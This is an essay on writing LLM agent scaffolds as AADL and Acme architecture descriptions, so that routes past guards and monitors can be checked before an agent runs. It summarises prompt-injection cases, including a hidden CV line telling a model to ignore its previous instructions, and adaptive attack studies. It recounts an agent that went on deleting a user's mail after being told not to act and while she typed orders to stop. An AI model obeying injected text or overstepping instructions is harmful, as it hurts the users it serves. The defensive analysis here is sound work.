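# Checking the Permissions and Monitors of LLM Agents in a Formal Architecture Description

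## Why check an agent's structure before it runs?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, such as reading a file or paying a bill, and ordinary software carries them out. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are also built on LLMs. The agent scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and links to other agents.

Engineers of aircraft and other systems where failure is costly often describe a design's parts and connections in a formal language before building it. A computer can then check this architecture description for faults. Two such languages are AADL (the Architecture Analysis and Design Language), which grew out of avionics, and Acme, which came out of academic research on software design in the 1990s. An agent scaffold also consists of parts and connections, and some of them, such as permissions and monitors,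 exist only to keep the model within bounds. A permission is a right, such as the right to call one tool function. A monitor inspects messages or actions and can block them or raise an alarm. So it should be possible to describe a scaffold in the same way and work out, before the agent starts, what the model could bring about. How useful that would be depends on how an agent runs.

### The agent loop

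Take an agent that handles a company's invoices. It can read the mailbox, look up suppliers and pay them, and a clerk asks it to deal with the morning's post. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, sets out the cycle that follows:

1. The scaffold sends the model the conversation so far (the clerk's request and some standing instructions) together with a list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
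2. The model returns either an answer for the clerk or a structured request, for example to call the mailbox tool and fetch the unread messages.
3. The scaffold runs the requested operation.
4. The scaffold adds the request and its result to the conversation and sends the whole thing to the model again.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model returns something other than a request, normally its final answer.

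According to Anthropic, "The model never runs anything on its own." The agent affects the outside world only in step 3, through ordinary code, so this is where a permission can be enforced. But a few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's own servers, and the company's code normally receives those calls only after they have finished, too late for a check there to stop them.

The conversation grows with every pass. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, handles this growth. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When the conversation exceeds a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the old text with a shorter substitute. The agent continues from the substitute, and the model no longer sees anything left out of it.

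Many agents also keep notes between sessions. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, memory is a directory of files. The model issues a request to create, read or change a file, and the application carries it out through the same loop as any other tool. The application's code must reject any file path outside the directory to keep the model out of the rest of the disk. A note that the invoice agent saves on Monday can come back into the conversation on Friday, regardless of who first supplied the text.

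An agent can also hand work to another agent. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, explains that the transfer appears to the first model as a tool with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". The second agent then takes over and by default receives the entire conversation history. Unless developers add a filter, an agent that reads strangers' mail passes their words to an agent that may be able to send them money.

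### Why an instruction is no boundary

The clerk's request, the company's rules and a supplier's invoice all reach the model as text in one conversation. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in what the model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. David C describes a recruiter's CV-scoring system in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so.

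The title refers to an older attack, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack by fixing the command's structure before adding the user's text, so that the database can never read the text as a command. An LLM can't separate commands from other text in this way, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C doubts that a complete fix for LLMs will ever exist and advises designers to rely on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

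Suppose the invoice agent's standing instructions include "never pay without approval". This instruction makes an unapproved payment request less likely, but it doesn't change step 3, so the scaffold still pays if such a request is made.

An agent can cause harm without any attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small trial inbox. The real one was so large that it triggered compaction, which removed the instruction, according to Yue's account, reproduced in Willison (2026). The agent began deleting mail and continued while she typed orders to stop. The diagnosis is Yue's own, but it fits the way compaction works, because her rule was a piece of text that the scaffold could discard.

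*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get round a model's refusals). The original reports for most of these defences said that almost no attacks succeeded. The team attacked each defence adaptively, with a program or a person proposing an attack, seeing how the defended system responded, and revising the attack. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two of the twelve closely resemble the sentence about approval. One repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and the other marks which text to trust. Success rates against these two were as low as 1% on a standard set of fixed attacks, but above 95% for both under adaptive attack. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a validation step that company policy required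 before the user's task could go ahead. An invoice could contain a similar false claim about an approval.

Models have improved since then, and by autumn 2026 the best resisted nearly all the attacks people had written for a large public contest. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models against attacks by AI agents in 100 scenarios, each with text planted to make the model call a tool unrelated to its task. Sixteen agents worked together on each scenario, with up to 320 tries between them. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model, resisted the attacks in 66% of the scenarios, and the other six did so in 1 to 10%.

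Those figures come from tests with harmless tool calls, such as logging somebody's blood pressure, and a model might refuse a suspicious payment more often. The researchers also switched off the defences that Google places outside its Gemini models, to measure the models alone. The study's comparison of different attackers seems more informative. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every scenario through the first 150 tries when a weaker model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ran the attack, but the figure fell to 87% when Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack against itself. A resistance rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, and attackers will have better models next year.

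*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection in agents that hold tools as an authorization problem rather than a content problem. On this view, whether the model can recognise a bad instruction matters less than whether anything can stop the resulting request, such as a payment, from going through.

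### Testing, blocking and checking the design

Testing means running the agent on chosen inputs and observing what it does. One bad run proves that a failure is possible, and many runs give an estimate of how often it happens. Tests also reveal failures that nobody thought to look for, and only tests can show whether the agent handles invoices well. They cannot show that a failure will never happen, because the possible inputs include every text that anyone might send. Nasr and colleagues argue that the best evidence an evaluation can give for a defence is that evaluators tried hard to break it and failed. Test results can also go out of date, because a new model or an edit to the instructions can change behaviour that previously passed.

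Run-time blocking puts a monitor between the model's request and its execution. The monitor can check the details of the actual call, such as the payee and the amount, and refuse it regardless of why the model made it. The evidence for this kind of defence is better, if still thin. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks every tool call against explicit rules, with a small open model as the agent. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote by hand to get past Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They describe this as one small data point and leave stronger, automatically optimised attacks for later work. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a similar result from a benchmark that adapts its injections instead of reusing a fixed list. On one model, five defences had kept the success rate of the fixed attacks close to zero, but the adapted attacks got through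 all of them except Progent.

A monitor can check only the kinds of event that its rules mention. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must read a message before replying to it. The agent reads the message, leaks a password and then replies. A monitor with rules only for reading and replying would report no violation. Rules that forbid everything they do not expressly allow would catch the leak, but no rule can catch a call that never reaches the monitor. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can access, covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. That arrangement may be reasonable, but somebody has to notice it, and watching the sandbox run is a poor way to find out what it does not cover.

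A pre-run check uses a description of the agent's parts and connections to work out what the agent could do, without running the model. Nobody can predict the model's output, so the analysis has to allow for any output. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that can search the web and hand work to a second agent, which can send email once someone approves. Analysing the program can't establish whether the handoff will happen on a given day, but it can show that the handoff is possible, that text from the web could be passed along with it, and that the email tool requires approval. The paper's analyser, which works from source code, checked 5,399 real agent programs and found 238 risks of untrusted text reaching a powerful tool.

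Because the analysis allows for everything, it raises false alarms, reporting some routes that the running system will never use. But a clean result covers every input. If every route in the description from the model to the payment tool passes through a monitor, and the running system matches the description, no wording of an invoice can create an unmonitored route. The result doesn't show how often the model will try to find such a route, or whether the clerk will approve a forged invoice. Before the check can run, someone has to state exactly what must never happen, and research on agents has neglected this step. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 355 papers and found that testing received the largest share of the work and requirements the smallest.

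### A model, a guard and a payment tool

In an architecture description, a component is a part that computes or stores something, such as a model, a tool or a memory store. A connector describes a way for components to interact, such as a call, a message channel or a shared store. A port is a named point through which a component interacts with others. Lecture slides from Linköping University explain that ports show only where data has to flow in and out, without specifying what carries it.

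The part of the invoice agent that matters most needs three components. The model has a port for making requests. The payment tool has a port that accepts payment orders. Between them stands a guard, a short conventional program that holds each request until the clerk approves it. With each arrow standing for a connector, the wiring looks like this:

```
model.request     -->  guard.incoming
clerk's screen    -->  guard.approval
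guard.released    -->  payment.order
```

The second line matters as much as the others because approval arrives at its own port, from a screen the model cannot write to. If the guard instead searched the conversation for the word "approved", it could mistake text in an invoice for approval.

This description treats the model as an untrusted component, so the analysis assumes that it can do anything its ports allow. The analysis therefore doesn't have to predict what the model will do, and it covers a model that is confused, is following injected instructions or has lost its original instructions in compaction. The guard and the payment tool, however, must work as described, which is easier to establish for a short program with fixed rules than for an LLM.

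Now suppose that a developer, while fixing something else, puts the payment tool on the model's own list of tools and forgets to take it off. The description gains one line:

```
model.request     -->  payment.order
```

The three components haven't changed. The guard still passes its own tests, and the instructions still include the sentence about approval. Tests of the whole agent may pass too, because the model may keep sending its requests through the guard for months. A program that follows the arrows finds the second route immediately.

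Without that extra line, the model can request any payment at any time, in response to any text, and money still moves only after the guard releases it. This guarantee depends on three connectors, a short program, and a payment tool that accepts orders only from the guard, not on the model's training. Real agents have dozens of tools, shared memory, and other agents to which they can delegate work. Can the connections in such a system still provide guarantees that the model cannot?

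## What can AADL and Acme describe and check?

Acme and AADL can both express a wiring diagram like the invoice agent's as text that a program can read. Acme began as a common format for moving descriptions between the architecture languages of different research groups. AADL came from avionics, where a description must also specify when each piece of software runs. Most of the differences in what the two can check come from these origins.

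### Acme's components and connectors

*An Overview Of Acme*, which draws on a 1997 paper by David Garlan, Robert Monroe and David Wile, introduces the language with a client that sends requests to a server. The description below has the same shape, with the invoice agent's model as the client and the guard as the server:

```
System invoice_agent = {
  Component model = { Port request; };
  Component guard = { Port incoming; };
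  Connector call = { Roles { caller, callee } };
  Attachments {
    model.request to call.caller;
    guard.incoming to call.callee;
  }
}
```

The arrow in the earlier diagram is now a connector named `call`. It has two roles, which are its ends, much as ports are the ends of a component. An attachment joins a port to a role. It can't join two ports directly, so every interaction goes through a named connector. Some connectors have more than two roles. A broadcast, for example, might have one announcer and any number of receivers.

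A component or connector can also contain a more detailed description of its insides, called a representation. For example, the guard could be a single component in the main description, while its representation shows a queue of held requests and a program that reads the clerk's answers. Further links match the inner ports to the outer ones.

Acme records everything that isn't structure in properties, each with a name, a value and usually a type. A designer could use them to give the payment tool a spending limit or mark the guard as trusted. Acme treats properties as "uninterpreted values", and an Acme tool that doesn't recognise one should preserve it unchanged for other tools. A permission written as a property therefore has no effect until some rule or program reads it.

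An Acme description can also be read as a statement in logic. The one above means that a model, a guard and a connector exist, that they are distinct, and that the two attachments hold. It also means that there are no other components, connectors or attachments. Logicians call this last part a closed-world assumption, and a safety argument needs it. Without it, there could be unlisted connections, so nobody could conclude that the model has no direct route to the payment tool.

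### Writing a rule in Armani

Monroe (1998), in *Capturing Software Architecture Design Expertise with Armani*, extended Acme with a language for rules about structure. Armani rules use the "for all" and "there exists" of ordinary logic, but a variable may range only over a finite set, such as the components of one system. A checker can therefore always settle whether a rule holds by trying every case. This rule, with its variables renamed, requires every end of every connector to be attached to something:

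```
Invariant forall c : Connector in self.Connectors |
  forall r : Role in c.Roles |
    exists m : Component in self.Components |
      exists p : Port in m.Ports | attached(p, r);
```

The word `self` stands for the system being checked. In the invoice example, the checker takes the connector `call` and finds that its first role, `caller`, is attached to the port `model.request`. For `callee`, it tries `model.request` and finds no attachment, then tries `guard.incoming` and finds one. Both roles are attached, so the rule holds. If someone deleted the second attachment, the checker would find no port attached to `callee` and report a violation.

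A worked example in Monroe's manual contains a mistake that shows why such rules are useful. The example describes a library with a database and four client programs. Two of its lines evidently should attach the database to the connectors of two different browsers, but both name the first browser's connector, so the second browser's connector has nothing attached at its other end. The example follows a set of rules for client-server systems, none of which forbids this. The rule above would forbid it, but the manual includes that rule only for pipe-and-filter systems, in which data flows through a chain of processing steps.

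The library's administration program also has an `access-clearance` property set to "high". No rule in the example uses this property, so changing it to "low" would not affect the check.

In Armani, a style is a named collection of types and rules. A system that declares a style must satisfy all of that style's invariants. For each element in the description, the checker compares property values with their types, looks for the ports and properties that each declared type requires, and evaluates the invariants, including those inherited from more general types. It rejects the description if any of these checks fails. Styles can also include heuristics, which are rules of thumb, such as one that warns about unattached ports.

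A component satisfies an Armani type if it has *at least* the ports and properties that the type lists, which could easily mislead someone who used types for permissions. For example, if a designer defines a read-only mailbox as a component with a port for fetching mail, a mailbox with a second port for sending would also satisfy that type. To exclude it, the designer would need an explicit rule about which ports may exist, like the one the pipe-and-filter style has for its own components.

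### The same fragment in AADL

SAE's *Architecture Analysis & Design Language (AADL)* (2004) is the first edition of the AADL standard, from a body that publishes engineering standards for vehicles and aircraft. It covers embedded real-time systems, both their software and the hardware underneath. In AADL the model and the guard look like this:

```
system Model
  features
    request : out event data port Payment_Request;
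end Model;

system Guard
  features
    incoming : in event data port Payment_Request;
end Guard;

system implementation Invoice_Agent.i
  subcomponents
    model : system Model;
    guard : system Guard;
  connections
    c1 : port model.request -> guard.incoming;
end Invoice_Agent.i;
```

The fragment omits the short declarations of the data type `Payment_Request` and the outer system's empty interface. AADL separates a component's type, which describes what other components can see of it (mainly a list of ports), from its implementation, which describes what is inside it.

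Every AADL component belongs to one of fourteen fixed categories, listed in *AADL Concepts in SysMLv2* from HAMR, a tool that generates code from architecture descriptions. The software categories include threads, which are units of running code, and processes, which are protected areas of memory that hold threads. The hardware categories include processors, memory and buses. The "system" category covers combinations of these components.

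Ports have a direction and come in three kinds. Hatcliff, Hugues and colleagues illustrate them with a thermostat in *Formalization of the AADL Run-Time Services*. The thermostat's sensor publishes the temperature on a data port, where each new reading overwrites the last. It uses an event port, which carries no content, to signal that the temperature has changed. The controller sends commands to the fan through an event data port, which carries a message and queues it until the receiver is ready. Payment requests need an event data port because a second request on a data port could overwrite the first before the guard had read it.

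AADL has several further constructs that matter for agents:

- A flow declaration records a route through a component, for example from the guard's incoming port to the port where it releases payments. For the model such a declaration proves nothing, because an untrusted component may send whatever it receives out through any of its output ports.
- Modes describe alternative configurations and the events that switch between them. The invoice agent might have a night mode without the payment tool.
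- Property sets define the names and types of properties. The standard ones cover matters such as how often a thread runs, and a project can add its own, for instance to record how far it trusts each source of text.
- Annexes add whole notations to the core language. One of them describes a component's behaviour as a state machine, another describes how faults arise and spread, and a language called AGREE attaches contracts to components in a similar way.

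### What a connection does at run time

Acme leaves the meaning of a connector to its users. A designer can declare that `call` is a remote procedure call and attach a formal protocol to it, but only a tool that supports the protocol's language can interpret the protocol. AADL connections can carry properties but have no roles or behaviour of their own, so anything that filters or delays messages has to be a component. Unlike Acme, though, the AADL standard defines what happens when a message travels along a connection.

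It does so largely in prose, which different tools can implement differently. Hatcliff and colleagues ask, for instance, whether a sender receives an implicit acknowledgement when its message arrives. An acknowledgement would send some information backwards along the connection, and an analysis that tracks secrets should report that flow. They also found that AGREE and BLESS, another language for describing AADL components, make different assumptions about how components handle input and output. Their 2022 paper replaces part of the prose with formal rules for threads and ports. The rules forbid a thread to fetch new input in the middle of a computation. The standard allows this, but many existing analyses would give wrong answers if a thread did it.

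Larson and Ahmad (2025), in *Formalization of the AADL Run-Time Services with Time*, simplified these rules and added time. They begin by flattening a description into a pair, M = (T, X). T is the set of threads. X is a set of ordered pairs of ports, and (p, q) belongs to X exactly when a connection runs from p to q. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. The clock or an arriving message wakes a thread.
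2. The thread receives everything waiting at its input ports. Anything that arrives later has to wait for the next round.
3. The thread computes its outputs from those inputs and its own stored variables.
4. The infrastructure copies each output to every port that X pairs with it.

Step 4 is the useful step for a safety argument because messages move only along the pairs in X. So a program can treat X as a directed graph and search it for routes.

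A guard may also need to track time, for example to drop any payment request that the clerk has ignored for ten minutes. Larson and Ahmad point out that the AADL standard defines no timeout service, even though one of its annexes relies on timeouts. They supply one, in which a timeout of length *d* expires at time *t* if one of a chosen set of ports had an event at *t* − *d* and none of them has had an event since.

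Their version assumes that queues never overflow, and it omits error recovery and mode changes. The omission of mode changes matters for agents, because a mode change is AADL's closest equivalent to an agent gaining or losing a tool.

### Consistent and still unsafe

OSATE, the open-source editor for AADL, checks a description against the standard's naming and legality rules. For example, every name must refer to something, and a connection between two components must run from an output to an input of a matching type. In Armani, a description is consistent if its attachments join ports to roles, its elements have what their types require, and all its invariants hold.

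Consider again the developer who leaves the payment tool on the model's own list. In AADL the mistake adds one line:

```
c2 : port model.request -> payment.order;
```

The model sends payment requests and the payment tool accepts them, so the types match and the directions are right. The payment tool's port now has two senders, which AADL permits for event data ports. OSATE has no error to report, because the text correctly describes an agent that can pay without approval.

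Armani can forbid the shortcut with a single rule:

```
Invariant !connected(model, payment);
```

The built-in function `connected` is true when a connector directly joins two components, so this rule catches the extra line. It doesn't catch an indirect route, in which the model calls a scheduling tool that calls the payment tool. Another built-in function, `reachable`, follows longer routes but ignores their direction and what they pass through, so it is true even in the safe design, where the route from the model to the payment tool runs through the guard.

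The designer wants a rule that every directed route from the model to the payment tool passes through the guard. An Armani rule can call a Java function, so someone could write one that searches for routes that bypass the guard. But Monroe leaves the meaning of such outside functions undefined and makes the user responsible for them, so an error in the search could let an unsafe design through. AADL's core language has no equivalent of Armani's invariants, though add-ons such as Resolute let users write such rules.

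Consistency also depends little on what happens inside a component. For example, a guard that releases every request has the same ports and types as one that waits for the clerk.

### Access rights on connectors

If connectors are objects, they can hold access rules. Ren and Taylor tried this in *A Secure Software Architecture Description Language* (2005) with Secure xADL, which extends an XML-based architecture language. In Secure xADL, a privilege is a permission that a component holds, and a safeguard is a permission needed to use one of the component's ports. Each component or connector also has a subject, the user on whose behalf it runs, and can have a policy specifying which requests to allow.

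Ren and Taylor's case study is a military application in which the United States and France share radar data without fully trusting each other. In the original design, special filter components remove sensitive messages before anything crosses the border. An alternative design uses two connectors instead. The connector leading to France has a policy that allows only messages of the type "Aircraft Carrier". This design is simpler, and other systems could reuse the connectors with a different policy. However, Ren and Taylor acknowledge that the connectors see all the traffic, so an attacker who breaks into one also gets the secrets.

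The 2005 paper describes access rules but leaves checking them to future work. Ren (2006), in *A Connector-Centric Approach to Architectural Access Control*, supplied an algorithm for the question of whether component A may use component B:

1. If no path leads from A to B, refuse.
2. Otherwise, find the last element on the path before B, and collect all its privileges. Some are its own, some come from its type or from the system that contains it, and others reach it from its neighbours through connectors.
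3. Collect B's safeguards and any policy that applies to B.
4. If there is a policy, follow it. If there is none, allow the access only if the collected privileges include every safeguard.

Privileges pass through a connector unchanged unless its policy blocks or replaces them. In one of Ren's examples, a procedure call doesn't pass on the right to write to the password file. Ren argues informally that the whole check reduces to finding paths in a graph, which standard methods can do. Ren also used the approach to model the security of the Firefox browser and other systems.

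This is close to what an agent's designer needs, but it has two serious gaps. First, the algorithm assumes a graph without cycles, and an agent's graph has one, because the model calls a tool and the tool returns its result to the model. Ren suggests cutting a cyclic graph into pieces but warns that this could change what the result means for security. Second, where several paths lead from A to B, the architect picks one to check or goes through them one by one, and an attacker could use any path left unchecked. The default treatment of privileges would also be awkward, because a guard that reported back to the model after each payment would give the model the guard's right to make payments unless a policy prevented it.

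### The tools today and SysML v2

AADL's tools are in active development. Wrage (2026), in *New stable release*, announced version 2.19.0 of OSATE in August 2026 and noted that AI coding agents had helped write some of it. HAMR can generate a program skeleton from a description, including the communication between components. Other tools build on OSATE, including BriefCASE, which adds monitors to a design. Acme has no standards body behind it. The Armani manual was still labelled a "first public draft" in its January 2001 revision, and a team choosing Armani now will probably have to maintain some of the tooling itself.

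The most likely successor to AADL is version 2 of SysML, a general systems engineering language that is much more widely used. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium, maintains SysML and published version 2.0 as a formal specification in September 2025 (OMG, 2025). Like AADL, it has both a textual form and diagrams. It also lets users define connection types with their own attributes, which brings it closer to Acme's connectors. According to Sireum's *HAMR SysML v2*, the AADL committee is working with OMG on how to express AADL's concepts in the new language. HAMR's developers have already converted several AADL models to SysML v2, including one of an infant incubator, and generated working code from them.

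The move isn't finished. Litwin, Amundson and colleagues (2024) translated a model from a US defence research project in *Transforming AADL Models Into SysML 2.0* and identified gaps between the two languages. HAMR still needs its own version of the AADL library, which differs slightly from the one OMG's working group released. HAMR's documentation also gives the size of a 64-bit number as 48 bytes instead of 8. A type checker would accept that too, because 48 bytes is a valid size.

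## How is an LLM agent written as components and connectors?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a description of an LLM agent in AADL or Acme. In *Mining Architectural Models in the Wild*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2026) collected AADL files from GitHub in March 2025 and kept the 1,115 that passed OSATE's checks. They sorted these files into seven domains, including aviation (27% of the files) but none for AI agents. Their survey doesn't rule out a private model or one published after March 2025.

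Work that combines LLMs with architecture languages usually uses the LLM as a modelling tool. For example, *Discovering the Relation Between Architectural Models and Reference Architectures* (2026) uses an LLM to match the parts of 64 AADL models to standard designs. Slides from Collins Aerospace (2026) report that OpenAI's Codex, when asked to write contracts for SysML v2 models, ran for more than half an hour without finishing one. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) comes closer to describing agents themselves. It gives rules for groups of agents, based on the enterprise language of ODP, an older standard for describing distributed systems.

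So a designer who wants to check an agent in AADL or Acme has to decide how to write down each of its parts. One workable mapping is:

| Part of the agent | Written as |
|---|---|
| Model and its conversation | One untrusted component per conversation |
| Memory | A store with separate ports for reading and writing |
| Tool | A component with one port per function |
| Tool call | A connector that carries data in both directions |
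| Handoff | A connector that carries the conversation to another agent |
| Human approver | A component with its own connector to the guard |
| Shared model service | Nothing, if it keeps no state between requests |
| Permission | A port on the agent, with a property that names the function |

### The model and everything it reads

A model outputs all its requests in one stream of text, so separate ports for fetching mail and for making payments exist only because the scaffold rejects every other request. The code that rejects them is therefore part of the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a proved property to hold in the running system.

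*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) divides each agent into an LLM, a set of tools and a memory. For a wiring check, it is often simpler to draw the model and its loop as one component with the agent's name. The component's internal details can go in an Acme representation.

AgentVerify, a checker discussed in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), treats the LLM as a "non-deterministic oracle", which is in effect the untrusted component in the invoice example. Any of its inputs can affect any of its outputs.

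That assumption is pessimistic, but the context window makes it hard to avoid. *AGATE* (2026), a defence that tracks where an agent's text came from, lists prompts, tool descriptions, retrieved documents, files, memory and messages from other agents among the window's contents. The model reads all of this together, so it would be wrong to draw the company's instructions and a stranger's email as inputs to two separate parts of the model.

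Tool descriptions, which are easy to forget, enter the conversation before the model has called any tool, so a tool from an outside supplier has an arrow into the model as soon as someone installs it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) mentions an attack called a rug pull, in which a tool changes after its user has vetted it but is still trusted.

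Separate conversations can be separate components. *AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow language in which a `task` starts a fresh conversation and a `step` continues an existing one. Suppose a task reads a customer's email, and a program extracts only a six-digit order number from the task's answer. The next task receives six digits that the customer may have chosen, but none of the customer's sentences. If the designer had used two steps in one conversation, the second step would have received the whole email.

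*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) defines a formal notation for what enters the context at each call. The notation lacks a clean way to describe agents that run at their own pace and share a store that any of them can change. This limitation matters because shared memory creates some of the routes that are most important for a safety check to find.

### Memory and tools

A single port called "memory" would hide whether an agent can read from a store, write to it, or both. The difference matters because stored text can influence an agent that reads it, and an agent that writes to the store can influence whatever reads it next. An agent that can only read the refund policy can't corrupt it, and an agent that can only write to a log can't be misled by what the log contains.

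Tools need similar treatment because a tool can offer more functions than an agent needs. A mailbox tool may fetch, send and delete messages when the agent only needs one of these functions. Gertler and colleagues describe a reported vulnerability in a link between the code editor Cursor and the database service Supabase. The link exposed database operations to the agent, which could follow instructions in user-supplied text with its own authority. If a description shows such a link as one connector called "database", no rule can allow the agent to read records while forbidding it to change them.

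A tool's own description is a poor guide to its functions. *ACaM* (2026), which models what agents can do, identifies those functions from the tool's code instead. It uses conventional program analysis wherever that gives an answer and an LLM only for the rest, and the LLM's output can't override anything the analysis has established.

Tools that search the web or open web pages each need an arrow out of the agent as well as an arrow into it. The model writes the search query and the search company receives it, so a search can send data out even though designers often call it "read-only" because it changes nothing on the web. For example, an agent that has just read a customer's order could put the customer's name and address into a search. Opening a web page is riskier, because the page's address can contain stolen data and an attacker can own the server that receives it. The agent then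 also reads text that the attacker wrote.

Whether a lookup is harmless depends on what the receiving system does with the query. A company can inspect its own order database to confirm that it keeps nothing from a query after answering, but it can't inspect somebody else's website. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* describes an agent with a database connection and internet access that could read a table and send it to an outside address before controls tuned for human speed had reacted.

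### Other agents, people and the model service

A handoff is a connector from one agent to another. With OpenAI's default settings it carries the whole conversation, so everything that could influence the first agent can influence the second. If the second agent reports back, the description needs another connector in the opposite direction. AgentSPEX lets one workflow call another with named parameters, which carry less than a whole conversation, but a parameter that can hold free text can also hold an injected instruction.

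A person who approves actions is also a component. In the invoice example, the clerk's approval reaches the guard from a screen that the model can't write to. But if the clerk relies on the model's own summary of the invoice, an arrow runs from the model to the clerk. The design is safer if the guard shows the clerk the payee and amount from the payment request it is holding. The model then can't describe one payment to the clerk and request another, though the clerk can still make a mistake.

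*AGATE* doesn't accept the model's claim that somebody has approved an action, and its trusted base includes the genuine delivery of approvals. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a saved "allow" rule could make an agent skip its policy check, so the description should include saved approvals and the order of the approval step and the policy check.

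Two agents may also use the same model service, such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. If that service is drawn as one untrusted component, the check will report that each agent using it can influence all the others. Drawing a separate model for each agent avoids these false alarms, but it is correct only if nothing in one agent's requests can affect the answers to another's. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) relies on the same assumption. Its type system stops an agent's code from using a second LLM to leak data, provided that the service behind the LLM keeps nothing between queries, which the infrastructure has to guarantee. A designer should record the assumption as a property, because a feature that remembers users across conversations could break it.

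### A refund desk in Acme

An online shop might use two agents, Reader and Refund. Reader reads customers' messages in Inbox and can answer them through Reply. Refund looks up purchases in Orders and can send money through Pay. Both agents can read and write Notes, a shared file where Reader might leave a message such as "order 118204: kettle arrived broken".

To keep the example small, suppose that Inbox hands over the next message without taking any argument, and that Reply and Pay return nothing. Orders neither stores the queries it receives nor passes them on. The two agents then hold eight permissions:

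| Agent's port | Permission | Where data goes |
|---|---|---|
| Reader.mail | Inbox.fetch | Inbox → Reader |
| Reader.answer | Reply.send | Reader → Reply |
| Reader.recall | Notes.read | Notes → Reader |
| Reader.save | Notes.write | Reader → Notes |
| Refund.lookup | Orders.lookup | Orders → Refund |
| Refund.pay | Pay.send | Refund → Pay |
| Refund.recall | Notes.read | Notes → Refund |
| Refund.save | Notes.write | Refund → Notes |

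In Acme, the first of these permissions looks like this:

```
System refund_desk = {
  Component Inbox = {
    Port fetch = { Property offers : string = "Inbox.fetch"; };
  };
  Component Reader = {
    Port mail = { Property permission : string = "Inbox.fetch"; };
  };
  Connector fetch_mail = {
    Roles { caller, callee };
    Property data_goes : string = "to caller";
  };
  Attachments {
    Reader.mail to fetch_mail.caller;
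    Inbox.fetch to fetch_mail.callee;
  }
}
```

The other seven follow the same pattern, each with its own port on the agent and its own connector. The property `data_goes` is necessary because an Acme connector has no built-in direction. For a web search its value would be "both".

An Armani rule can enforce these permissions by requiring the caller's `permission` to match the callee's `offers` whenever a connector joins two ports. If a developer accidentally attaches Reader's `answer` port to Pay, the checker reports a mismatch because the port's permission is "Reply.send" and Pay offers "Pay.send".

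If a developer gave Reader a new port with the permission "Pay.send" and attached that port to Pay, the rule would not catch the change, because the two strings would match. The shop therefore also needs a rule that only Refund may hold "Pay.send".

Under both rules, Reader has no permission to pay anyone. Its authority, meaning everything it can cause directly or by influencing others, may still exceed its permissions, because the arrows lead from Inbox through Notes to Pay.

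### The same desk in AADL

AADL ports have directions, so the lookup in Orders needs two ports on each side:

```
system Refund
  features
    query  : out event data port Order_Query;
    result : in event data port Order_Record;
    pay    : out event data port Payment_Order;
    recall : in event data port Note;
    save   : out event data port Note;
  properties
    Desk::Permissions => ("Orders.lookup", "Pay.send",
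                          "Notes.read", "Notes.write");
end Refund;

system Orders
  features
    query  : in event data port Order_Query;
    result : out event data port Order_Record;
  flows
    answer : flow path query -> result;
end Orders;
```

In AADL, a designer who forgot that a lookup sends something out would have nowhere to put the query. In Acme, the same designer could write "to caller" without noticing the omission. AADL therefore seems safer for this purpose.

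The flow declaration records that a query affects the answer returned to the agent that sent the query. Orders is ordinary software, so an analysis can rely on the declaration once someone has confirmed that the code keeps no log of queries. The shop would define its own property, `Desk::Permissions`, and, as in Acme, would need a rule to enforce it.

AADL can also describe Notes more directly, as shared data that components require access to. A standard property marks each component's access as read-only, write-only or read-write. This fits memory well, but Larson and Ahmad's run-time rules reduce a system to threads and connections between ports. Access to shared data is not a port connection, so a search of those connections would miss the route through Notes. If Notes has its own ports, the search can find the route.

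Both agents belong to the category "system", which does not specify timing. To apply the run-time rules, the shop would have to divide each agent into threads and decide what triggers each thread.

### The nearest existing descriptions

Engineers already draw agents in other notations. Rausch and Wittek (2026), in *Describing Agentic AI Systems with C4*, report a method from industry projects, including a system that writes test scripts and an app that estimates resale prices. C4 is a popular way to draw software at four levels of detail:

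- The context level shows users, external systems, the LLM and the artifacts that pass between them, such as a test report.
- The container level shows which machine runs what and which protocols connect them.
- The component level shows agents, their tasks, shared memory and quality gates, which send work back if it fails a check.
- The code level adds individual tool calls and prompts.

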